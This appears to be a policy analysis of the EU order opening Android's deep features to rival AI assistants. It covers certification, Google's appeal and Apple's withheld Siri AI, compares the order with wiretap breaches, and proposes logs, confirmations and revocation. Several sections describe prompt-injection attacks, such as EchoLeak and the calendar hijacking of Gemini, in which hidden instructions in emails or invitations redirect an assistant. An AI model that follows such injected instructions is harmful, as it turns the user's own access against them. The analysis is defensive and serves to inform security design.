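The word "hidden" is harder to justify. Rivals get this access under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google, so if Android tells the user when Gemini is listening, it can do the same for another assistant. Google also keeps its general right under Article 6(7) to take measures necessary to protect the system's integrity, and EU data protection law still applies. But a criminal can ignore the law and needs only the user's agreement, and an app that poses as an AI assistant has a much more plausible reason to ask for access to the microphone and screen than one that poses as a video player.

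The line between features that require a certificate and those that don't is also odd. Context-aware intelligence requires one, partly because it draws on the contents of the screen and the phone's sensors. An assistant without a certificate can't use that system to produce suggestions, but it can receive the live screen and could presumably send it to its own servers for analysis. Context rights alone can be enough to leak data, as they were in EchoLeak.

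The Commission justifies certification on the grounds that the features concerned are sensitive. Its public explanation gives no reason for treating a live microphone as less sensitive than the ability to dim the display, which counts as system integration and does need a certificate. Of Google's three objections, this one has the strongest support in the published measures.

### The user override

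Kleidermacher and Liderman also wrote that the measures require Google to let users bypass certification and grant screen automation to any app. They called such loopholes "a gift to scammers", who already talk people into handing over access.

Neither the Commission's questions and answers nor Wolters Kluwer's discussion of the certification rules mentions an override. The questions and answers say that users can consent to access and that Google may limit the restricted features to certified assistants, which suggests that an assistant needs both consent and certification. Google had spent six months discussing the measures with the Commission, so it is unlikely to have invented the override, but it could have described a narrow exception in broad terms.

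Users can lift Android's block on accessibility access in the settings, so a criminal could talk a victim through doing so over the phone. The override would have the same weakness if it is as broad as Google describes.

The additional danger may still be smaller than it sounds. Unless Advanced Protection is on, a user can already give an app the accessibility permission, which provides much of the power that screen automation would. But the virtual window would help a thief, because the victim would not see the banking app open.

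There is also a good reason to allow an override. Without one, Google and the certifiers would decide which assistants people may use fully on phones they own, and a hobbyist who wrote an assistant for personal use would have to apply for a certificate. If the measures allow it, Google could meet both concerns by requiring a long delay before the override takes effect, as the EU's new payment rules do for higher spending limits.

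### Outside certifiers

Google's third objection is that independent companies will be able to certify assistants alongside Google. Kleidermacher and Liderman wrote that apps could gain access to restricted features in this way "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". They want outside experts to advise while Google keeps the final say on approving, suspending and removing assistants.

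Wolters Kluwer's reading of the measures contradicts much of this. On that reading, Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke any certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google also writes the terms that certifiers apply, subject to comments from the Commission and others, and can suspend an assistant in an emergency. But it apparently cannot veto each certificate before an outside firm issues it.

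A veto would have some security value. Google can see attacks across a very large number of phones and may know something about an applicant that a testing laboratory does not. But a veto would also let Google hold back any competitor's assistant at launch. The same conflict arose in open banking, where European law gave public supervisors the power to license firms and left banks only a limited right to block them. The Android order leaves more of the power with Google, which has a competing product.

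### The interests behind the letter

Google earns money by keeping people on its own services, and people have a reason to choose Gemini if only Gemini has deep access to Android. Google's security staff may be sincere in their objections, but the company would have a motive to object even if the risks were slight.

Twelve outside experts co-signed the August post, and several have a commercial interest. DEKRA, Applus+ Laboratories, SGS and TrustCB all test or certify products. They could earn fees if Google had to send more assistants and features through certification, and some might apply to become certifiers. They could still get this work if Google kept the final decision, as it proposes. A testing laboratory probably knows better than a competition lawyer how software fails, but these signatories' support is weaker evidence than the same statement from people with nothing to gain.

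Much of the post's evidence is about fraud in general, such as a survey in which 44% of users encountered a mobile scam every day and figures on AI-written phishing emails and imitated voices. It shows that criminals already target phones heavily, but not how much fraud the order would add, since a scammer with a fake voice does not need access to an assistant.

The post is more persuasive about a conflict between two EU laws. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to design products securely from the start. DEKRA argues that the Act seeks to minimize a device's exposure, while the DMA opens powerful functions to outsiders. The two laws can be compatible if the functions stay closed until both a user and a certifier have approved an assistant, but they are less compatible where no certificate is required. The Commission says only that the Act continues to apply, which leaves Google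 to work out how to satisfy both.

### The case for opening Android

Colville (2026), in *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*, responded to the two companies before the final decision. He works for Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against corporate concentration. At a privacy conference in Brussels, he heard Apple call the plan for Google's Android "a privacy and security disaster". He took this as a sign that both companies fear losing control of their platforms more than they fear each other.

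That plausibly explains why Apple spoke up, but its argument could be correct even if its motive is selfish. Colville accepts that a more open system gives careless and malicious developers more opportunities, but argues that the companies exaggerate the danger and that independent experts should assess it.

He mainly compares phones with desktop computers. Users and developers have extended systems such as Apple's macOS for decades without the breakdown that the companies predict for phones. Millions of people now connect AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to their computers.

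The comparison shows that people can live with open systems, and that Apple itself sells one. It is weaker evidence that the risk is low. Desktop users have put up with a great deal of malware over those decades, and phone makers separated apps partly in response. Phones also hold the codes and fingerprints that protect bank accounts. Most of the desktop record predates assistants that a stranger can redirect with an email, and people have not used AI agents on computers for long.

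Colville also points out that researchers have found security flaws in Gemini and that malicious apps have got into both companies' app stores. The calendar attacks on Gemini support him. A second assistant on a phone still gives attackers a second program they could hijack, but users could also leave an assistant with a poor record, which is hard when only one works properly.

Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics think tank, made the competition argument before the decision. People generally carry one phone, so a company shut out of that phone cannot serve them on mobile. Ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, by which time Gemini might have no serious competitor left on Android. This is a strong reason to require access early, but it does not address how safely Google can provide that access, and a year may be too short to settle that.

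### The departure from the Apple decision

Most critics of certification say that it protects users too little, but Wolters Kluwer's analysis argues that it gives Google back control over access that the DMA was meant to open. The five restricted features cover most of what makes an assistant useful, so a rival cannot match Gemini until Google, or a certifier that Google has approved, certifies it.

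The April draft had no such regime. It listed 13 features and required that all apps have equal access to them. The analysis counts 12 features in the final measures, but the Commission counts 11, apparently because it now treats access to Google's own apps as part of structured integration.

The change is also hard to reconcile with a March 2025 decision in which the Commission told Apple how to open the iPhone to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and watches. The Commission said then that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7). It added that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access, leaving integrity as the only ground. A gatekeeper could not exclude others merely because it did not trust them, since nobody outside the company can verify trust.

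Several conditions in the Android measures closely resemble tests of trust. Google may ask about a developer's reputation and procedures, and phrases such as "adequately hardened" give no number the Commission could check. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, the Commission most likely sees AI agents as a different kind of risk from headphones.

That distinction would be sensible, because an AI assistant can read an email from a stranger and then operate the owner's apps, which headphones cannot do. Some of the restrictions could also fit under integrity, because an attacker who hijacks an assistant with control of the phone's settings has arguably compromised the operating system. The argument is weaker for an assistant that only reads app data, because the harm is to privacy and the system may still work as designed. The Commission had not published its full reasoning when the analysis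 appeared on 22 July.

The analysis also criticizes how Google's compliance will be supervised. In several places, the draft required Google to provide a particular kind of programming interface, which outsiders could test. For wake words, for example, it required an interface through which developers could register the sound to listen for, while the final measures require only that developers be able to register it. The draft would also have required Google to supply monthly progress reports in a form the Commission could publish. Under the final measures, Google must automatically supply a public version only of the final report on each feature, and of the other reports only if the Commission asks.

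Flexible wording lets Google redesign an interface that turns out to be unsafe. But fewer public reports will make it harder for competitors to spot unfair treatment and for independent researchers to spot a weak design before it reaches millions of phones.

### Apple's missing Siri

Apple faces the same duty on the iPhone and has responded by withholding a product from Europe. In June 2026 it introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, and announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (Apple, 2026) that Europeans would not get it with the next iPhone and iPad software. The company said regulators had accepted none of its proposals for launching it while "safely supporting other virtual assistants". Apple gave no date for a European launch, according to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026).

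Commission spokesperThomas Regnier, quoted in *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, blamed Apple, which he said had been "simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met the EU's privacy and security standards. Without the text of Apple's proposals, outsiders cannot tell which side was unreasonable.

Apple planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on its Mac computers, to which these DMA duties do not apply, so it cannot consider the assistant itself too dangerous for them. It objects to giving other assistants comparable access on phones, and Colville asks why it permits other companies' AI systems on the Mac. He also notes that Apple delayed a translation feature for its AirPods headphones in the EU, then released it with access for competitors. He suspects that Apple is again hoping customers will pressure the Commission.

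The tone has since improved. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*, described a 30 June video call between Tim Cook of Apple and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as constructive. Apple released its major software updates in September without Siri AI on European iPhones. Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, reported that Apple said in October it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward. On the same day, Apple left the EU out of the launch of HomeView, a tablet with a speaker.

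*Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), from the German site MobiFlip, described the outlook in early November as "optimistic", but Siri AI had still not arrived. The article treats the legal explanation as a pretext. It says Apple could have launched the assistant without some functions, and suggests that the product was unfinished, since the test version still lacked many languages. That suggestion is a guess, although missing languages would be an obstacle in Europe whatever the DMA required.

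Whoever is to blame, the episode shows a drawback of Article 6(7). The article can require a company to share a feature it offers, but the company can avoid sharing by not offering the feature in Europe, which leaves users there without the new assistant or the competition.

### Google's appeal

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed to the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. The appeal covers the Android order and a second order issued on the same day as the first, which requires Google to share search data with competitors under Article 6(11) of the DMA. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also said that Android was already open.

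The company asked the court for interim measures, which would suspend an order until the judges decide the case. *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that such measures are for cases that risk serious harm and that "that's the case in 6(11)", the search order. The spokesperson did not make the same claim about Android in that statement.

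This is hard to reconcile with Google's warning in August that the Android measures could cause "irreparable harm" without rigorous safeguards. The timetable may explain it. Google has to start sharing search data in January 2027, but rivals don't get the Android features until the summer, and Google can still influence the certification terms. A court is unlikely to treat a risk as urgent when it is almost a year away and depends on rules nobody has written yet.

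An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision. Unless the court suspends this one, Google must publish its draft certification terms by 1 February 2027, even as it argues that the decision is unlawful.

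## What the cases share, where they differ and what follows for AI assistants

In the table below, "the user" is the person whose calls, data or money the access exposed.

| Case | Who the access was for | Did a law require it? | Did the user know of it? | Where the compromise began | Missing control | How the misuse came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece, 2004–2005 | Police in countries that require wiretapping | Not yet in Greece | No | The switches | Software for managing taps, and staff to watch the function | Text messages failed to arrive |
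| Salt Typhoon, US carriers | Police and intelligence agencies | Yes | No | Other parts of the network, at the two carriers the FBI described | Updates, safe passwords and good logs | Investigators began work in 2024, years after the first intrusions |
| Google, 2009 | Investigators with court orders | Google had to answer the orders, but no known law specified the database | No | An employee's click on a malicious link, according to officials | Not public | Google found the break-in; officials revealed the loss of records three years later |
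| FBI network, 2026 | The FBI | It held the results of legally required access | No | A third party | Not public | Abnormal entries in the system's logs |
| Android's accessibility interface | Disabled people | Partly; American law does not require opening it to every app | Yes, but criminals lied about the app | The user's phone | A limit on which apps could ask | Money went missing |
| Open banking | Licensed financial firms | Yes | Yes | No public case of a hijacked firm; criminals deceive payers | Protection for people tricked into paying | Customers and banks report fraud |
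| Microsoft's and Google's assistants, 2025 | The assistant's user | No | Yes, but not of the hidden instructions | Emails, invitations and notifications | A reliable way to tell the user's instructions from a stranger's | Researchers went looking |

The role of the law varies a great deal. CALEA and PSD2 both clearly compelled companies to provide access, but only CALEA has led to a public scandal. PSD2's licences, identity checks and refunds may explain part of the difference. A foreign intelligence service also has more reason to break into a wiretap system than to read a stranger's bank statement.

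### Recurring failures

Two of the paths existed before anyone had a good way to control them. Vodafone's switches could copy calls before its staff could manage taps, and Android let any app ask for the accessibility permission long before Google offered a mode that limits that permission to verified tools. EPIC's *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (2024) reports that the ACLU, EPIC and EFF objected in 1997 to putting CALEA into effect before the industry had settled its security procedures. The work went ahead anyway. Security procedures covering only the wiretap systems would not have kept Salt Typhoon out of the carriers' routers, though they might have made the wiretap systems harder to reach from there.

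The Android order puts checks before access for the five restricted features, since Google must publish its final certification terms three months before rivals can use them. But a live feed from the microphone, camera or screen needs no certificate and depends mainly on the user's consent.

Another recurring problem is that valuable records are stored in one place. Google's database covered thousands of surveillance orders, and the FBI's network held returns from many investigations. For AI assistants, that place is likely to be the maker's servers, which may store the requests, screen contents and saved memories of millions of people. Someone who broke into those servers could take the records without attacking any phones. The order helps a little by letting rivals run models on the phone, so that less data has to leave it.

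Several of the intruders got in by ordinary means, such as an unpatched router or a link that an employee clicked. An assistant's maker also has suppliers, staff computers and a system for sending out updates. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026), a briefing for the free-market think-tank network EPICENTER, compares the Android plan to the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty update from a reputable security company disrupted computers worldwide. CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. The order's 11 features do not include kernel access, so the comparison exaggerates the danger of mass crashes, but it rightly shows that one company's mistake can reach all its customers at once.

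Investigators also tended to find the intrusions late. The Athens intruders listened for months until a fault in their own software exposed them, and Salt Typhoon had been inside American carriers' networks for years. Bank customers usually notice theft much sooner because money disappears, while people whose messages a stranger has read may never notice.

An intruder could abuse context rights without anyone noticing, which is a reason to guard them at least as carefully as action rights. The order guards them less carefully, because it leaves the microphone feed uncertified.

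### How far the comparison with wiretaps holds

CALEA requires carriers to carry out lawful wiretaps unobtrusively so that the people being tapped don't find out, which also makes it very hard for a customer to notice an illegal tap. Users choose an AI assistant, see some of its work and can normally delete it. This advantage shrinks when the assistant works in a virtual window or listens in the background, because users know it is there but not what it is doing.

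Other people have not chosen it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a user's partner sends a message asking about a flight, and the assistant shows the user the flight number from an email. To do this, the assistant has to process the partner's message, which the partner may never have agreed to. People talking near the phone may not have agreed to have their speech processed either.

An intruder can reach many more people through a telephone exchange than through a single phone. The software in Vodafone's switches could have tapped about 4,000 subscribers, while a hijacked phone mainly exposes its owner. But the phone reveals more about that person. American officials recommended encrypted messaging after Salt Typhoon, but an assistant that reads the screen can see the messages decrypted. Apple made a similar objection to the April draft, which is valid even though Apple has a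 commercial interest in the outcome.

Only a few agencies are allowed to order wiretaps, whereas any company that meets the conditions may offer an assistant. The Commission says that services other than AI assistants will also be able to request the restricted features, through a separate process. The more companies have access, the greater the chance that one of them is careless. But the number of authorised users mattered little in the wiretap cases, because the intruders were not authorised (unless the anonymous account of the Athens operation is right). Open banking admits many firms and has had no comparable known failure, which suggests that checking each firm matters more than keeping the number small.

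The biggest difference is that a stranger can steer an assistant through what it reads. A switch copies a call without acting on what the callers say, so nobody can redirect a wiretap by talking on the line. Năsulea and Năsulea note that OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks software weaknesses, ranked prompt injection (steering a model through its input) as the top vulnerability of language models in 2025.

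The closest parallel in the older cases is the bank customer whom a caller persuades to send money. The customer's access is legitimate and every technical check works, but someone else has decided what the customer will do. The history of wiretapping is a poor guide to this risk and probably understates it. Licences and certificates can keep out dishonest companies, but a certified assistant from an honest company may still follow instructions in a hostile email.

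### Cases chosen because they failed

The table includes the wiretap cases because somebody broke in, so they cannot show how often required access fails. Estimating that rate would also require knowing how many such access paths have operated safely.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) reports that the FBI estimated that, after ten years and more than $450 million in spending, CALEA software was active on 10 to 20% of landline switches, about half of the mobile switches that dated from before 1995 and about 90% of the newer ones. So wiretap functions were running in much of the American mobile network by then, yet the best-known abuse of one had happened in Greece. Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007 that major break-ins to networks of any kind were "exceedingly uncommon".

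They also called such break-ins hard to investigate, so the low count is less reassuring. The Athens software might have run much longer without its text-message fault. Google's loss of surveillance records became public only because former officials talked, and European supervisors do not have to publish the incident reports they receive from payment firms. The real number of failures is probably higher than the number made public, but nobody outside the companies and agencies can say by how much.

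Selection bias also weakens the list of recurring failures. Old passwords and missing updates turned up at carriers that Salt Typhoon broke into, but they may be just as common at carriers that nobody attacked. Finding out which weaknesses matter most would require inspecting both groups. These weaknesses are worth fixing even without such a study, because investigators know that hackers used them.

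The objection is weaker for prompt injection. PromptArmor and others ran the same attacks against many models and published both the failed and the successful attempts. Those results show how easily an attacker could hijack an assistant under test conditions, but not how often criminals try.

The wiretap cases show what can go wrong and how much harm it can do, which is enough to judge whether a proposed safeguard deals with a real weakness. Like air accident reports, they mostly cover failures, so they can help make systems safer but shouldn't be used alone to calculate the overall risk.

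### Tiered access and other designs

Năsulea and Năsulea propose three levels of access. At the first, any registered developer could use ordinary app interfaces. At the second, access to the microphone, the screen, sensors, wake words and the phone's AI chips would require an independent security audit under the Cyber Resilience Act. The third covers search data, which Google must share under a different part of the DMA. Both authors work for an institute that promotes economic freedom, and EPICENTER takes no taxpayer funding. Their scepticism about the DMA is therefore unsurprising, but they accept that Google's advantage over rival assistants is a real problem.

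The EPICENTER plan appeared in April 2026, before the Commission's draft, and the final order adopts part of its idea. The plan requires an audit for live microphone and screen access, but the order does not require certification for either. The plan does not classify structured integration, so it is unclear whether an assistant that sends messages through other apps would need an audit.

An audit could have kept many banking trojans away from the accessibility interface, if criminals could not persuade users to bypass it. It would have done little to prevent EchoLeak, because Microsoft would presumably have passed. Auditors also have few specific criteria to test agents against so far. Kleidermacher and Liderman point out that the European standard for securing AI systems, published in December 2025, is general and does not yet cover the specific risks of agents.

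Năsulea and Năsulea cite PSD2 as a precedent for their tiers. PSD2 separates permission to read accounts from permission to start payments, but it also settles who pays for unauthorised payments. The EPICENTER plan has no equivalent liability rule, and neither does the Commission's public explanation of its order. Google risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover if it breaks the DMA by giving rivals too little access. It is much less clear who would compensate a user whose certified assistant followed a scammer's instructions. Without a liability rule, assistant makers have less reason to spend money on resisting such attacks.

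The EPICENTER paper also recommends an automatic review of the order whenever AI capabilities change significantly. Such a requirement could have helped with CALEA, which the FCC extended to broadband in 2005 without discussing whether intruders might use the new interfaces. It is particularly important for the Android order, because Google must give rivals each new function of the covered features as soon as its own services get it. Access will therefore grow automatically, but the Commission's explanation does not provide for a new security review each time. However, someone would have to define a significant change in advance, and companies would probably argue about whether one had happened.

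Heather West, writing for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, proposed rating each new interface as low, moderate or high risk. Each interface would need a formal assessment before anyone switched it on, covering how attackers might misuse it and what could go wrong at the companies that supply its parts. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would help review the results.

The assessment before launch that CEPA proposes is close to what the campaigners wanted for CALEA in 1997. An assessment of Vodafone's new switch software might have revealed that the wiretap function came without its controls. For Android, an assessment would require the Commission or Google to explain why a live microphone feed needs no certificate. But an assessment before launch would not have kept Salt Typhoon out of routers that carriers left unpatched for years afterwards. CEPA would also allow deadlines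 to be extended because of the results, which would give a company in Google's position a reason to keep finding problems.

West also argues that rivals should get equivalent functions but not necessarily the same internal privileges. An assistant that needs a flight's arrival time could receive that one fact without permission to search the whole inbox. This applies least privilege better than the order does, since the order's consent covers whole features. It could have limited the damage from both EchoLeak and the calendar attacks, where the assistants could reach far more than the user's question required. But Google would decide which functions count as equivalent, and a narrow interface can easily leave a competitor with a worse product.

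*Opening Pandora's Interface*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), is about the legal grounds for such limits. In its Apple decisions, the Commission left gatekeepers little room to restrict access for security or privacy reasons. ICLE warned that if the Commission applied the same reading to AI assistants, a gatekeeper could do less to protect what appears on the screen or plays through the speakers than to control an app from outside the official store. It asked for an explicit interpretation of Article 6(7) that leaves room for security controls.

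The certification rules partly achieve this, but they still don't cover the live screen and speaker feeds that worried ICLE. Clearer legal grounds would not protect anyone by themselves. For years, Google was free to restrict the accessibility interface but left it open to almost any app.

*Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), objects to the April draft but proposes no alternative design. ITIF is a think tank that considers the DMA to be aimed at American firms. It argues that assistants already compete on Android, since Perplexity has got its app onto Samsung phones with a wake phrase. It also argues that constant background activity would drain batteries. Its strongest security objection was that the draft opened sensitive features to every app, but the Commission has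 since changed this for the five restricted features.

ITIF would prefer that the DMA not apply to AI assistants. Google and the phone makers would then keep choosing which assistants get deep access. That would keep out many malicious apps, but it would not have stopped the attacks on Gemini, because Gemini already had Google's approval.

Apple suggested that other companies' assistants send requests to an AI agent built into the operating system instead of accessing apps and personal data directly. The agent would carry out permitted actions and block harmful ones. This resembles CALEA's rule that a carrier's employee must enable each tap. Apple's design could stop a malicious assistant from copying a whole inbox, and Apple says the system could keep sensitive screens out of every capture.

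But the agent could itself be hijacked. Google had put a main model between Gemini's calendar and home functions, and the attacker's text passed through it. Apple's design would be safer if ordinary program code enforced the limits and the language model only interpreted requests. The design would also let Apple see and refuse what a competitor's assistant was trying to do. Apple has an obvious interest in that arrangement, although public rules for refusals would reduce the problem.

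Adding controls can also harm competition. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) supports the April draft because it would keep Google from monopolising AI services. The paper notes that platforms have defeated earlier remedies with burdensome permissions and warnings. For example, Google had made other ways of installing apps technically possible but of little practical use. Safeguards that are each reasonable on their own can therefore keep competitors out if Google adds enough of them.

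The order forbids unnecessary friction and relies on certification, the user's consent and Google's power to suspend an assistant. Consent did not stop the banking trojans, and neither consent nor certification would have prevented EchoLeak, which involved a reputable product that the employee was using as intended. Three further controls, best placed in the phone's operating system, would reduce the harm in such cases.

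### Logs the user can inspect

At several breached carriers, investigators lacked the records to reconstruct what the hackers had done, but the FBI noticed the intrusion into its own network because of strange log entries. A phone could keep a similar log of when an assistant listened, which apps it opened and what it did in them. If an assistant told to order dinner had also opened the banking app, the log would show it.

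The operating system would have to write this log and store it where the assistant could not alter or delete it, even with control of the screen. In Athens, the intruders altered the switch's command for listing running programs, so technicians who relied on it saw nothing wrong.

Most people will rarely read such a log, but it would help a bank or security researcher after something goes wrong. The phone could also alert the user to unusual entries. The log cannot show what an assistant's maker does with data on its own servers. It would also be a detailed record of the user's life, which would make it worth stealing. Storing it only on the phone and deleting old entries after a few months would avoid creating another central collection like the ones at Google and the FBI.

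Outsiders need information too. A Wolters Kluwer analysis describes two ways to supervise a company, which the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz compared to police patrols and fire alarms. A regulator can look for violations itself, or it can publish enough information for others to notice them and complain. The analysis criticises the final order for relying more on the first approach than the draft did. Outside researchers found EchoLeak and the flaws in Gemini, which supports that criticism. If Google lets independent researchers test the new interfaces and publish their findings, more flaws should come to light before criminals use them.

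### Confirmation of single actions

If Android had made users approve each sensitive action on a system screen that the assistant could not tap, the victims of the calendar attacks could have stopped Gemini. The same control would have defeated Yair's later attack through notifications. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, and it would not protect someone who believes a scammer's story.

Asking users for consent too often would make the control useless. Ashwini Rao of the security company Eydle, quoted by Kleidermacher and Liderman, warns that consent fatigue gets much worse when an assistant carries out a long series of steps. Rao suggests judging the risk by the level of access, the range of data and the type of action. When a user orders a meal, the phone might let the assistant open the delivery app and choose the dish, then ask the user once before the assistant pays. It might also ask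 before the assistant deletes files or writes to a new contact, but not before it changes the screen brightness.

Scott Morton's concern about burdensome permissions also applies here. The fairest solution is to ask users the same questions whichever assistant is acting. Gemini users would then have to confirm payments too, so Google would have a reason to keep the questions short and few.

### Fast revocation

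Users need an off switch that the assistant cannot control. Năsulea and Năsulea call for permissions that users can reverse, but a legal right to withdraw consent is not enough if software can block the withdrawal, as most of the accessibility malware could. A combination of physical buttons that suspends all assistants would be much harder for malware to block.

Google also needs to be able to cut off an assistant on many phones at once. The order's suspension power may not cover a legitimate assistant with a newly discovered flaw, but the certification terms could make a demonstrated attack sufficient evidence for suspending it.

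A quick suspension can also be wrong. Wolters Kluwer compares this power to Google's existing tools for disabling apps remotely, which have sometimes flagged harmless apps. A small company might lose most of its customers during a mistaken suspension. Google also appoints the body that hears appeals, so a rival has reason to doubt that its appeal would be heard fairly. Google could be allowed to suspend immediately, but only for a few days unless an independent reviewer agrees to extend the suspension.

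A phone that suspends a hijacked assistant should preserve the log as evidence. The Register (2007) criticised Vodafone for erasing the rogue software and accounts instead of monitoring them, but leaving a hijacked assistant running to trace the attacker would put its users at too much risk. Revoking the assistant's access cannot recover data that has already left the phone, so the maker would also have to find out what its servers had received and tell the people affected.

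Some permissions should expire automatically. If the anonymous account of the Athens taps is right, the taps continued after the permission for them had ended. Many phone users will try an assistant once and forget that it can still read the screen. Android could require them to renew its access to the microphone and screen every few months, as European banks do for access to accounts.
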